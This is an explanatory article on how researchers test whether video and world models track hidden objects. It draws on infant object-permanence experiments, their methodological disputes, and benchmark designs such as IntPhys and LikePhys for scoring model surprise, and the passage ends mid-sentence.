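# Object permanence and occlusion tests for hidden state in learned video and world models

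## What does it mean for a video model to track what it cannot see?

Object permanence means treating an object as still existing somewhere while it is hidden. The term comes from developmental psychology, where Jean Piaget covered a toy with a blanket and watched whether an infant searched for it. Researchers now run similar tests on video models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of video, mostly by predicting some parts of a clip from others. When a ball rolls behind a screen, the model may keep track of the ball, or it may only predict how the visible screen and floor will look. Its predictions can look the same in both cases while the ball is hidden.

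Many of these networks are called world models, meaning learned models that predict how a scene will develop, in pixels or in internal features. Whether they keep track of hidden objects matters for planning. NVIDIA (2025) points out in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* that a planner that simulates the outcomes of its actions can do no better than the model it simulates with. If the model stops representing a mug when the cupboard door closes, the planner will make plans for a kitchen without the mug. Tracking hidden objects also matters for goals, because a goal about a real object must still refer to that object when no pixel shows it.

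### World state, observation and belief

The scene, the picture of the scene and the model's version of the scene are easy to run together. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey of video world models, keep them apart with three symbols:

- The world state $w_t$ is how things are in the scene at time $t$: the objects, their properties and relations, and physical quantities such as speed, in enough detail to predict what happens next. A ball behind a screen belongs to $w_t$ just as much as the screen does.
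- The observation $x_t$ is the frame that the camera makes from $w_t$. It depends only on what the camera can see from where it stands, and resolution and compression lose some of that too. Two different world states can therefore produce the same frame.
- The model's internal state $s_t$ is whatever the network computes from the frames so far, $s_t = f(x_1, \dots, x_t)$. The network has no other access to $w_t$, and $s_t$ may be incomplete or wrong.

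The hidden state is the part of $w_t$ that the current frame does not show but that may affect later frames. The simplest way to produce hidden state is occlusion, where something in front of an object blocks it from view.

A single frame of an opaque screen does not show whether there is a ball behind it. In *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) list object permanence, along with velocity and acceleration, among the things that no single observation reveals, so a model needs some way to use past frames. Some world models keep a running summary and revise it with each new frame. According to Wang and colleagues, most large video generators instead use the stored past frames themselves as their "state", and the network processes these frames each time it makes a prediction. If the network can use only the last $k$ frames, an object that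 went out of view before then no longer appears in the input, and the network cannot recover it.

Since the frames do not fix $w_t$, the most that anyone can compute from them is a probability for each way the scene might be. This is the belief, $P(w_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out the standard way to update it one frame at a time. Without actions, which a passive video does not need, there are two steps:

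$$P(w_t \mid x_{1:t-1}) = \int P(w_t \mid w_{t-1})\, P(w_{t-1} \mid x_{1:t-1})\, dw_{t-1}$$

$$P(w_t \mid x_{1:t}) \propto P(x_t \mid w_t)\, P(w_t \mid x_{1:t-1})$$

The first line moves the old belief forward according to how the world changes. The second gives more weight to the states that would have produced the new frame. A trained network does not have to compute anything like these equations. A network's "belief" means only what its internal state or predictions imply about the hidden state, with no claim about consciousness.

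### A ball behind a screen

Suppose a small ball rolls from left to right at 24 pixels a second, the speed used in the synthetic test scenes of *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). It passes behind a screen 72 pixels wide, a width invented here to keep the arithmetic easy. Ignoring the ball's own width, it is hidden for 72/24 = 3 seconds, or about 22 frames at the scenes' rate of 7.5 frames a second. After 1 second it is 24 pixels in from the left edge of the screen, after 2 seconds it is 48 pixels in, and after 3 seconds it comes out on the right.

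The ideal belief keeps following the ball behind the screen. At each frame, the first step shifts the ball 3.2 pixels to the right. The second step takes in a frame that shows only the screen, which rules out every position in the open and leaves those behind the screen unchanged. Even these frames carry some information, because they show that the ball has not come out early. Uncertainty grows while the ball is hidden. If the frames before it disappeared gave its speed only to within 2 pixels a second, the ball might emerge at any time between about 2.8 and 3.3 seconds.

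Three kinds of predictor give different results for the hidden ball. The first fills in the gap from neighbouring pixels in the same frame. Those pixels show floor, so it predicts floor behind the screen and bare floor at the far edge at 3 seconds. The second copies the last clear view, so its ball stays at the left edge. If the screen is lifted after 2 seconds, the predicted position is 48 pixels behind the real ball, and this predictor also shows no ball at the far edge at 3 seconds. Only the third, which tracks the ball, moves it along behind the screen and predicts that it comes out on the right after 3 seconds.

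If the ball had stopped just inside the left edge, the copying predictor would have been exactly right, so a test with a stationary object cannot distinguish copying from tracking. Xie and Alanwar render each of the three guesses as a world (ball gone, ball static, ball moving) and measure which one a model's prediction is closest to.

During those 3 seconds, though, all three models predict the same visible frames of a screen in front of a floor, so they would score equally on predicting those frames. To tell them apart, a tester has to query them about the region behind the screen or wait until the object is due to reappear at the screen's far edge.

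If someone reaches in from behind the screen and takes the ball away after 1.5 seconds, every frame up to the moment when the ball should come out is still identical, pixel for pixel, to the one in the undisturbed scene. Since $s_t$ depends only on the frames, it is identical too, so no model can detect that the ball has gone. A model should not be marked down for still placing the ball behind the screen, because that is the right inference from those frames, even though it is false.

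Only the model's reaction to the reveal at 3 seconds is informative, because that is when the two scenes first differ on camera. The tester can then compute the model's surprise, a measure of how badly it predicted what appeared. One common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome. Suppose the tracking predictor gives a 95% probability to the ball coming out. Its surprise is 0.05 if the ball comes out and 3.0 if it does not. A predictor that fills in or copies might give the ball 5%, so its surprise would be 3.0 if the ball comes out and 0.05 if it does not. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, use nearly the same case, a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears, to explain how to test for object permanence.

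If the ball does not reappear at the far edge of the screen, it may have stopped behind the screen or left the scene. A good model would assign some probability to each possibility until somebody lifts the screen.

The example also shows why a convincing video is poor evidence of tracking. Wu and colleagues distinguish temporal coherence, where neighbouring frames match, from world consistency, where some possible course of events could have produced all the frames together. If a model generates a clip in which the ball rolls behind the screen and never comes out, every pair of neighbouring frames may fit perfectly. But if the ball has to keep rolling and nothing interferes with it, no course of events fits the whole clip. A video can also be world-consistent without being temporally coherent, as with a film that contains a hard cut.

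### Three kinds of model

Researchers have run these tests on three main kinds of model, which differ in what they predict and therefore in where a representation of the ball could appear.

V-JEPA predicts masked features. In the current line from Meta, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe, the software cuts a clip into small blocks, two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels in area, and drops some of them. An encoder turns the remaining blocks into features, one list of numbers for each block. A predictor takes these features, together with markers for the positions of the missing blocks, and outputs the features that the missing blocks ought to have. Training reduces the distance

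$$\lVert P(E(\text{visible blocks}),\ \text{missing positions}) - \bar{E}(\text{whole clip}) \rVert_1$$

at the missing positions, where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the predictor and $\bar{E}$ a slowly updated copy of the encoder that receives the whole clip. The model never draws a picture. Assran and colleagues see an advantage in this: the features can keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, and drop what is not, such as the exact place of every leaf on a tree. For a tester the convenience is that the predictor will answer for any region that the tester masks, including the region where the ball should be. It will also predict the features of coming frames from past ones, and Garrido and colleagues take the distance between that prediction and the features of the frames that actually follow as the surprise.

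Cosmos, in the version that matters most for these tests, predicts the next token, much as a language model does. NVIDIA first compresses the video into a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 64,000, squeezing it eightfold in time and sixteenfold in each direction of space. A network then learns to give a high probability to each token in view of those before it, by reducing

$$-\sum_i \log P(v_i \mid v_1, \dots, v_{i-1})$$

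where $v_i$ is the $i$-th token. Such a model has only the past to go on, like an observer in front of the screen. It also supplies probabilities directly, so a tester can feed it one continuation with the ball and one without and compare the two sums. The reach is short. Xie and Alanwar give the smallest Cosmos model of this type clips of 33 frames, the extent it trained on, which is 4.4 seconds at their frame rate. The ball's 3 seconds behind the screen would fit, with little to spare. And a comparison has to stop early: once the first tokens with a ball in them have gone in, the model has seen the ball, and predicting the rest of it takes no memory. Xie and Alanwar therefore score only the first stretch of video in which the two continuations differ.

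Diffusion video generators start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a clip remains. In training, the software mixes a real clip, usually in compressed form, with random noise $\epsilon$ of varying strength, and the network learns to recover the noise by reducing

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_k, k, c) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

where $z_k$ is the noisy clip at step $k$ and $c$ is whatever the user supplies, such as a text or the opening frames. A generator of this kind delivers a finished clip, so the plainest test is to give it the ball's approach and look at whether a ball comes out on the other side. Two features of these systems complicate the reading. Some of them work on all frames at once, with information passing from later frames to earlier ones as well as forwards, so the model may settle the reappearance and the disappearance together and never have to carry anything across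 the gap. The text can also do the work. Wang and colleagues ask whether a generated apple falls because the model captures the dynamics of the scene or because the prompt mentioned falling, and the same doubt attaches to a ball that emerges after a prompt about a ball rolling past a screen.

The boundaries between the three are loosening. The first Cosmos release already included both diffusion and next-token models, and *Cosmos 3* (2026) presents a single architecture that combines next-token reasoning with diffusion-based generation. Results for "Cosmos" therefore need to be labeled with the specific model.

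### Reading a fact out of the features

A prediction shows what a model does with the ball. To find out whether information about the ball is present anywhere inside the model, researchers freeze the model's weights and train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one fact from the model's features. Assran and colleagues evaluate their encoder on six standard classification tasks, using a small four-layer network as the probe. Xie and Alanwar use logistic regression, a simpler classifier, to predict whether a ball is present.

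To test for the ball behind the screen, a tester could make many clips, half with the ball and half without, and run them through the frozen encoder. The tester would then train the probe on the features of some clips to answer "ball" or "no ball", and test it on the rest. Accuracy near 50% means that this probe can't detect the ball. Accuracy near 100% means that the features differ in a way that a simple rule can pick up, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the model uses that difference. V-JEPA's predictor learns to output the same kind of features as the encoder, so the tester can also apply the probe to the predictor's output. If the probe detects the ball in the encoder's features but not in the predictor's output, information about the ball was lost between them.

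The probe has to be simple, because a powerful classifier could calculate the ball's current position from its visible approach. The probe would then be tracking the ball instead of the video model doing so.

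## How do experiments with infants test for hidden objects?

Infants cannot report what they think is behind a screen, so psychologists infer it from the infants' behavior. Disputes about how to interpret the results also apply to tests of video models that copy these experiments.

### Search tasks and the A-not-B error

In Piaget's test with a covered toy, infants younger than about 9 months did not try to lift the cover, although they could lift a cloth and grasp a toy. He concluded that for these infants an object stopped existing when it went out of sight.

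Infants who search for hidden objects still make a characteristic mistake. In the A-not-B task, an experimenter hides a toy under box A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides the toy under box B, which is just as easy to reach, while the infant watches. Infants of 10 months or younger typically reach for A again, while 12-month-olds typically don't. Piaget thought the younger infants still tied the object to the action that had recovered it before.

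An infant may represent a hidden toy and still fail to search for it. To get a covered toy, the infant has to move the cloth in order to grasp the toy. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, point out that by Piaget's observations, infants begin to combine actions in this way at about 9 months, which is also when they begin to search. The A-not-B error also depends on more than memory for the object. Linda Smith and Esther Thelen found that 10-month-olds could search correctly if they stood up for the B trial instead of sitting.

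Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, cite later reaching experiments which suggest that lack of coordination cannot explain every failure to retrieve a hidden object. But if it explains some failures, a failed search does not show that the infant has no representation of the object.

In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist T. G. R. Bower tried to test infants without requiring them to search for a hidden object. He moved an object along a track that ran behind a screen and recorded whether infants looked ahead to where it would reappear. Baillargeon and colleagues objected that an infant could pass by continuing an eye movement that began before the object disappeared. A video model that only extends a visible path would pass in the same way. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024), a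 review of the method that replaced Bower's, also reports that other researchers failed to replicate some of his results.

### The rotating screen

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman designed an event in which a hidden object would affect how a visible object could move. They hinged a wooden screen to the floor of a small stage, so that it could swing up and over like a drawbridge, and placed a yellow box behind it. If the box is still there after the screen hides it, the screen must stop when it reaches the box, because one solid object cannot pass through another. They measured how long infants looked, on the common assumption that infants look longer at new or surprising events. Psychologists now call this a violation-of-expectation test, which compares reactions to a possible and an impossible outcome.

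Each infant went through three phases:

1. Habituation. The screen swung back and forth through 180 degrees with no box on the stage. A trial ended when the infant looked away for 2 seconds, or after 120 seconds of looking. The trials continued until looking time over three trials in a row fell to half of what it had been over the first three, which took about seven trials on average.
2. Introduction of the box. The screen lay flat with the box in plain view behind it, for two trials of 3 seconds.
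3. Test. The infant saw two events in alternation, up to three times each. In the possible event the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event it carried on to 180 degrees, and when it returned the box was standing where it had been.

The experimenters produced the impossible event with a one-way mirror and a second stage that had no box. Once the screen hid the box, they switched the lights so that the infant saw a reflection of the second stage, where an identical screen completed the swing. Switching the lights caused a slight flicker and some noise, so they also used both stages during habituation to get the infants used to these changes.

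The 21 infants, with a mean age of 5 months and 12 days, looked reliably longer at the impossible event (F(1,83) = 13.66, p = 0.0004). Two observers who could not see the events timed the infants' looking through peepholes. A preference for novelty alone would have produced the opposite result. The infants had just watched the 180-degree swing until they lost interest, and the shorter swing in the possible event was new, so an infant who had forgotten the box should have looked longer at the possible event.

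Infants might also look longer at the 180-degree swing because it contains more movement. To check this, the experimenters tested another 22 infants with the box to one side, where neither swing would hit it. These infants showed no overall preference for either swing (F(1,88) = 0.67, p = 0.42). However, those who saw the 180-degree swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials, so they may have had some preference for the larger movement.

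Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment with younger infants and removed the box in the control condition. She reasoned that a box at the side might hold the infants' gaze, so equal looking times would be weak evidence of how they responded to the screen. The table gives the mean looking times in seconds.

| Infants | Swing of 180° | Shorter swing | Difference |
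|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box (12) | 29.2 | 17.7 | 11.5 |
| 4½ months, no box (12) | 15.1 | 16.2 | −1.1 |
| 3½ months, box, fast habituators (9) | 23.8 | 14.7 | 9.1 |
| 3½ months, box, slow habituators (11) | 23.5 | 27.7 | −4.2 |
| 3½ months, no box, fast habituators (7) | 17.1 | 19.8 | −2.7 |
| 3½ months, no box, slow habituators (12) | 20.3 | 18.3 | 2.0 |

At 4½ months the effect is large and disappears without the box, but the evidence at 3½ months is weaker. The younger infants as a group showed no reliable difference, and Baillargeon noticed only after inspecting the data that those who had habituated within six or seven trials behaved like the older infants. She then ran a third experiment with 24 new infants, using a Mr. Potato Head toy instead of the box. The whole group again showed no reliable difference, but the fast habituators looked at the impossible event for 22.0 seconds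 and the possible one for 14.2 seconds.

To react to the impossible event, an infant has to represent the box, remember where it stands and know that solid objects block each other. An infant who looks equally long at both events may lack any one of these abilities, so this result doesn't show that the infant lacks object permanence in particular.

### Obstacles, windows, numbers and containers

In 1986 Baillargeon tested whether infants expect a hidden object to block a moving one. Infants first saw an obstacle either on a track or behind it. A screen then hid the middle of the track, and a toy car rolled down a ramp, passed behind the screen and came out on the other side. The car's visible motion was the same in both cases, so infants had to remember where the obstacle was to recognize that the car could not have passed when the obstacle was on the track. In a 1991 version by Baillargeon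 and DeVos, the obstacle was a toy mouse, and infants reacted more strongly when it had been on the track.

In one such test, 4½-month-old girls noticed that an object had rolled through a hidden obstacle, but boys of the same age did not. Margoni and colleagues attribute the difference to depth perception from two eyes, which matures later in boys, so the boys could not tell whether the obstacle was in the object's path.

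Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues avoided the problem in 1992 with a different layout. A ball went behind a screen, where there was a wall, and the screen then lifted to show the ball at rest. As Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe the result, infants looked longer when the ball lay on the far side of the wall than on the near side. Boys and girls both detected the violation at 2½ months. The infants saw where the ball ended up but not how it got there, so they had to work out that it could not have reached that spot without passing through the wall or skipping part of the space in between.

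Baillargeon and Graber's 1987 experiment with 5½-month-olds is the infant experiment most like the ball behind a screen in the previous section. Infants saw a short or a tall toy rabbit move back and forth behind a screen with a window in its upper half. The short rabbit could pass below the window unseen, but the tall one should have appeared in it. Neither appeared, and the infants looked longer at the event with the tall rabbit. Other infants first saw two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, which suggested that one rabbit stopped before the window and the other set off from the far side. These infants looked equally long at both events.

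Karen Wynn's 1992 study of hidden addition and subtraction extended the method to number. If one object is behind a screen and a second is added, removing the screen should reveal two. Researchers still disagree about how much understanding of number these results imply.

Tests with containers also require infants to judge whether an object fits inside. In a 2003 experiment by Aguiar and Baillargeon, a hand held a ball on a rod above a tall container, a screen hid them briefly, and then the rod stuck out of the container as if the ball were inside. One container was wider than the ball and the other only half as wide. Infants of 6½ months looked equally long at both, although other experiments had shown that infants of this age take width into account. The four warm-up trials, in which the ball had gone into a wide container each time, probably led them to fail despite this knowledge. When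 the experimenters took the container out of the warm-up trials, or cut away its back half so that the ball went behind it instead of inside, infants looked longer at the impossible outcome.

Infants can also track an object without tracking its features. In a 2021 experiment by Lin and colleagues, a purple toy went into a container too small to hold two toys, and an orange one came out. Twelve-month-old infants showed no surprise unless the experimenters had first drawn their attention to the toy's colour. An infant can therefore pass a test in which the hidden object disappears but fail one in which it changes colour.

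### Did the infants expect anything?

Looking time also depends on what infants have seen before, and this is the basis of the main objection to these studies. Infants often prefer a familiar sight while they are still taking it in, and a new one afterwards. In an experiment by Rose and colleagues in 1982, infants of 3½ months preferred the familiar object after 10 seconds of exposure and a new one after 30. Bogartz and colleagues showed how this could produce the rotating-screen result. They start from a baseline looking time $L$ and adjust it in three ways:

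- They add $C_S$ if the screen's swing differs from the one in habituation, and subtract it if the swing is the same.
- They do the same with $C_B$ for the presence or absence of the box.
- They add $P$ if the event is impossible, and subtract it if the event is possible.

After habituation to a 180-degree swing without a box, the predictions for the two test events are

$$\text{possible: } L + C_S + C_B - P \qquad\qquad \text{impossible: } L - C_S + C_B + P$$

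and the difference, impossible minus possible, is $2P - 2C_S$. It is positive if infants react to impossibility ($P > 0$). It is also positive if they have no idea what is possible ($P = 0$) but prefer the familiar swing ($C_S < 0$). The original pair of test events cannot separate the two explanations.

To test whether familiarity and novelty could explain infants' looking times without object permanence, Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants of 5½ months to one of three events: a screen making a full swing with no box, a short swing up to a box, or a full swing through a box. Each infant then saw all three events, along with a short swing with no box. In a second experiment, 52 infants watched one of the two swings without a box either three or seven times before the test. Those who had seen it only three times were more likely to prefer the familiar swing. Bogartz and colleagues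 concluded that familiarity and novelty determined the looking times, and that the 1985 study should not count as evidence of object permanence.

Their equations also apply to Baillargeon's control infants, who saw the same two swings without a box. Neither swing is impossible then, so $P$ cancels and the difference should be $-2C_S$. For Baillargeon's 4½-month-olds, the difference was −1.1 seconds without the box and 11.5 with it, which makes $C_S$ about 0.6 seconds and $P$ about 6.3. On these figures, the infants had almost no preference between the swings, and nearly all of the effect came from the box being in the way.

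This assumes that two groups of 12 infants had the same preference between swings. A critic could reply that a new box distracts infants from the screen, so they keep preferring the familiar swing only when a box is present. The 1985 control counts against this, because it also included a new box, standing to one side, and the infants showed no overall preference. The experiments by Bogartz and colleagues also have a weakness, because a third of the infants in the first one repeatedly watched the screen pass through the box before the test. Margoni and colleagues warn that infants who see too many similar trials stop processing them closely, so these infants may have got used to the violation.

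Experimenters can also leave out the warm-up trials, so that infants can't form a preference for one test event through earlier exposure to it. Wang, Baillargeon and Brueckner did this in 2004 and still found that infants detected violations. This design rules out preferences that the experiment itself creates, but it still needs a control because infants may already prefer larger movements or odder-looking scenes.

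The psychologist Marshall Haith raised two further doubts in 1998. The first was that infants might feel only a vague unease at odd events, without knowing what was wrong. The rabbit experiment is good evidence against this, because the same odd event stopped holding the infants' attention once they had seen two rabbits. His second doubt was that, however many simple explanations a researcher excludes, more will remain. Bogartz and colleagues had proposed one for the rabbit experiment in 1997. They suggested that infants look only at the strip of screen level with the rabbit's face, which for the tall rabbit now contains part of a window. Margoni and colleagues find this implausible, since the window was about seven times larger than the face and infants would surely have noticed it during either event. The two-rabbit condition seems the better argument, because infants there showed no preference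 even though the strip contained the same window.

Baillargeon, who ran many of the original experiments, co-wrote that review, and she and her two co-authors say openly that it is not neutral about theory. They also agree with the critics that longer looking at an impossible event is never enough on its own, and that only control conditions can show what the infants were reacting to.

### What larger samples show

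*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants between 3 and 12 months old. Infants looked at unexpected events an average of 2.1 seconds longer than at expected ones, or about 25% longer. The standardised effect was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.37. In 62 of the 76 studies, infants looked longer at unexpected events.

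The true effect may be smaller, because one test for publication bias suggested that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, though another showed no sign of this. Corrected estimates were 0.17 and 0.23, both still reliably above zero.

Kunin and colleagues also measured how much longer infants looked at an expected event that was visually new than at the last event before the test. This novelty effect, at 0.24, was about the same size as the expectation effect, which is infants' longer looking at unexpected events. But the two effects did not grow and shrink under the same conditions, as they should if surprise at impossible events were only a response to novelty. The novelty effect was larger in studies that habituated infants fully than in studies with a fixed number of warm-up trials, while the expectation effect did not reliably differ between them. The expectation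 effect was weaker in older infants, while the novelty effect did not reliably change with age. The expectation effect was also about as large when the expected event was more novel than the unexpected one.

These results make it unlikely that novelty explains the method's findings in general, but they don't settle the dispute over the rotating screen. The earliest paper in the pooled set dates from 2005, and most of the studies test what infants expect of agents, such as taking the shortest path to a goal. One finding also fits poorly with Baillargeon's results. Among 499 infants in habituation studies, those who habituated faster reacted more strongly to novelty but no more strongly to violations, whereas Baillargeon's 3½-month-olds showed the effect only if they had habituated quickly. Her groups were small and very young, so the findings could both be right, but the difference between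 her fast and slow habituators is weak evidence for claims about infants of that age.

In *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, Dunn and Bremner (2016) habituated 6-month-olds to an object and then either showed them a new one or secretly switched the object for another. Looking time rose by a similar amount in both conditions. Only social looking (looks towards other people) was higher after the secret switch. So an increase in looking time does not by itself show that infants have noticed a violation.

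Psychologists still disagree about whether to use the method. Paulus (2022) argues that they should stop, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool for infant research.

### Design rules for testing machines

A model has no looking time, but a tester who uses surprise as the score faces many of the same problems.

The first rule is to make the visible events as alike as possible. In Baillargeon's 1987 experiments, the experimenters removed the box by lowering a platform, and they also moved the platform in the no-box condition so that the sound would be the same. Baillargeon added a pause to the possible event so that the box was out of sight for 7 of every 9 seconds, close to the 8 of every 10 in the impossible event. With video, a tester can make the two clips identical until the reveal, as with the ball taken from behind the screen.

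An object can wrongly vanish or wrongly appear, and both outcomes are worth testing because infants may respond to them differently. *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects* cites evidence that human infants look longer when an object unexpectedly disappears but not when one unexpectedly appears.

The second rule is to include a control without the hidden object. A large movement may be harder for a model to predict than a small one, whether or not a box is in the way, and its surprise would then be higher for the 180-degree swing in any case. The tester should therefore measure the difference between the two swings with the box and subtract the difference without it:

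$$(\text{impossible} - \text{possible})_{\text{box}} - (180^\circ - \text{shorter swing})_{\text{no box}}$$

For Baillargeon's 4½-month-olds, this difference is 11.5 − (−1.1) = 12.6 seconds. A model whose responses were unaffected by the hidden box would score about zero, however differently it responded to the two swings.

The third rule is not to treat a reaction as evidence of a belief until controls have ruled out a perceptual preference. A model's surprise may be high only because a texture is unusual or the brightness changes suddenly.

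Failures also need checking. Infants have failed these tests because they could not judge depth, because the events moved too fast or because earlier trials misled them. A model that fails on a cartoon ball may not have detected the ball at all, so the tester should first confirm that it can detect the ball in plain view. Infants get tired and give only a few data points each, which is why Margoni and colleagues think the method can show whether an expectation exists but not how strong it is. But a tester can run a model with fixed weights on thousands of clips, and so can measure the size of an effect as well as its direction.

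## How is the infant test given to a model, and how do models score?

With rendered video, a tester can make a ball vanish without mirrors or a second stage. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, used a game engine to build IntPhys, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule). Later tests of video models have followed its design. A system only has to output a number for how plausible each clip is, so very different models can take the test.

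### Four videos for every scene

In the simplest IntPhys scene, one or two objects stand on the floor. A screen rises until it hides them completely, then comes down to show one or two objects. The two openings and two endings combine into four videos. In the two possible videos, the number of objects stays the same. In the two impossible ones, one object becomes two or two become one. Each opening and each ending appears in one possible and one impossible video. Together, the two possible videos contain the same frames as the two impossible ones, pixel for pixel, so no single frame shows whether a video is possible.

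The simplest example to calculate is one where a ball is either present or absent. Suppose one model doesn't remember what was there before the screen went up, and another tracks the ball. The table lists invented prediction errors for each model on the four videos, with higher error meaning more surprise.

| Before the screen | After the screen | Possible? | Error without memory | Error with tracking |
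|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball | ball | yes | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| no ball | no ball | yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| no ball | ball | no | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| ball | no ball | no | 0.20 | 0.26 |

A ball is harder to predict than bare floor, so the model without memory has an error of 0.35 when the video ends with a ball and 0.20 when it doesn't. Its errors add up to 0.55 for the possible videos and also for the impossible ones. In practice, small random differences break the tie, so over many scenes this model is right about half the time, which is chance. The tracking model also has larger errors on a ball than on floor, but its errors add up to 0.50 for the possible videos and 0.64 for the impossible ones, so it passes.

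Summing the errors cancels the extra error from showing a ball, much as Baillargeon's no-box control cancels any preference for the larger swing. This works only with all four videos. With only the two that open with a ball, the tracking model would fail, because its error is 0.30 when the ball stays and 0.26 when it vanishes and leaves floor that is easy to predict. With only the two that open without a ball, the model without memory would pass, because its error is 0.20 when no ball appears and 0.35 when one does.

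Something like the first case may occur in practice. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) show an IntPhys pair for which three V-JEPA models had a higher error on the possible video, in the region where the violation appeared. They suggest, but have not tested, that this happened because the possible video contained a moving object there and the impossible one did not.

A crossed design can also reveal that a model's error depends on how a video ends, regardless of whether that ending is physically possible. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. The sphere either stopped at the height of the platform or fell past it. Stopping is correct on the platform and wrong over the hole, but V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error for stopping than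 for falling in both cases. When Hristov and colleagues classified the clips with a single error threshold, accuracy was 80.7% for the holes and 27.1% for the platforms, or 53.9% overall. If they had rendered only holes, the model would have looked competent. This experiment tests support and solidity, so it isn't evidence about permanence, but a permanence test that used only half of a crossed design could overrate a model in the same way.

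IntPhys has three blocks of scenes. The first tests object permanence, the second tests whether objects keep their shape, and the third tests whether they move continuously, without jumping from one place to another. Within each block, Riochet and colleagues vary the number of objects from one to three and the motion from none to a path with two occlusions. In the scenes with two occlusions, the second change undoes the first. For example, a ball may appear in the middle of the clip and be gone again at the end, so comparing the first and last frames doesn't reveal the change.

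They also vary whether the change happens behind a screen or in plain view, and half of the impossible events happen in plain view. A model that caught all the visible violations and guessed on the hidden ones would be right 75% of the time. Only the hidden violations test whether a model keeps track of an object it can't see.

### Surprise for each kind of model

For V-JEPA, the surprise is the error in the predicted features. Garrido and colleagues compute it in a short window that slides along the video. At each position $t$, the first $C$ frames of the window are the context and the last $M$ are the ones to predict:

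$$S_t = \lVert P(E(x_t,\dots,x_{t+C-1})) - \bar{E}(x_t,\dots,x_{t+C+M-1})_{\text{last } M} \rVert_1$$

As in training, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and $\bar{E}$ is the encoder's slowly updated copy. The same formula works for a pixel predictor such as VideoMAEv2, which learns to fill in missing patches of video, if normalised pixels replace the features.

For a next-token model, the surprise can be the negative log-likelihood of the tokens that follow the opening. If the surprise of two continuations differs by 3, the model assigned the less surprising one about $e^3 \approx 20$ times the probability of the other. A tester can also use prediction error, as *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) did for Cosmos.

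Diffusion generators don't give a probability directly, so *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) uses the generators' training loss instead. The method adds the same noise to a possible and an impossible clip and averages the loss over ten noise levels. Up to a constant, this loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, so a low loss is used as a proxy for a high probability. The proxy can be wrong, because the clip with the lower bound can still be the less probable one. The network also receives the noisy reveal along with the opening, so it can detect a mismatch without predicting the ending.

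Their score is the share of comparisons in which the possible clip does not have the lower loss:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{1}{M_r N_r}\sum_{j,k}\mathbf{1}\left[L(x^{+}_{r,j}) \ge L(x^{-}_{r,k})\right]$$

Here $L$ is the denoising loss, and within each variation $r$ of a scene the formula compares each of the $M_r$ possible clips $x^+$ with each of the $N_r$ impossible clips $x^-$. For a set of four IntPhys videos, that makes four comparisons. The tracking model from the table would get one of them wrong (0.30 against 0.26), for an error of 25%, although it makes no mistakes when the tester compares sums. Scores from different papers can therefore differ simply because the papers use different scoring rules.

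Multimodal language models take in video and answer in text, so they have no prediction error for the video. Garrido and colleagues showed them both clips of a pair and asked which one broke the laws of physics. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to choose in 10–15% of cases, and these counted as errors. A low score could mean the model lost track of the object, or that it couldn't compare two videos in one prompt.

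### Windows, averages and maxima

The window limits how long an object can stay hidden. On IntPhys, V-JEPA received 16 frames at 7.5 frames a second, which is about 2.1 seconds. The ball in the earlier example stays behind its screen for 3 seconds, so no window would contain both the ball's disappearance and the moment when it should come out. Sampling fewer frames a second stretches the window but makes motion jerkier.

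The tester also has to divide the window between context and prediction. Garrido and colleagues tried contexts of 2 to 10 frames out of 16 and reported the best result for each property. They chose the context length on the same clips they used for scoring, because the datasets mostly lack a separate tuning set, and they describe the results as the most the model can attain. This is a reasonable way to test whether the information is present, but picking the best of several runs slightly raises the score even for a model that guesses.

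On IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues did not have to choose a context length, because they could take the smallest surprise over all context lengths at each starting frame. They say this filters out spikes from harmless events, such as an object rolling into the picture. When they instead used a single context length for all properties and datasets, V-JEPA's scores fell only slightly. The best fixed setting was the shortest, with 2 frames of context and 14 to predict. They suggest that it may be easier for the model to keep predicting a visible ball over many frames than to recover one that was visible only early in the context.

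Scores can be lower when the context is fixed for all properties. On GRASP, a set of simulated clips, V-JEPA scored 66% in Garrido and colleagues' tests, with the context chosen for each property. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports 50.7% for the original V-JEPA with 2 frames of context throughout, and 57.8% for a version with additional training on physical time series. The models and the averaging also differ, so the context may not explain the whole gap.

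After that, the tester has one surprise value per window and needs one per video. Riochet and colleagues took the plausibility of the least plausible frame, which amounts to taking the maximum surprise. Garrido and colleagues compared the maximum with the average and found that each suits a different task:

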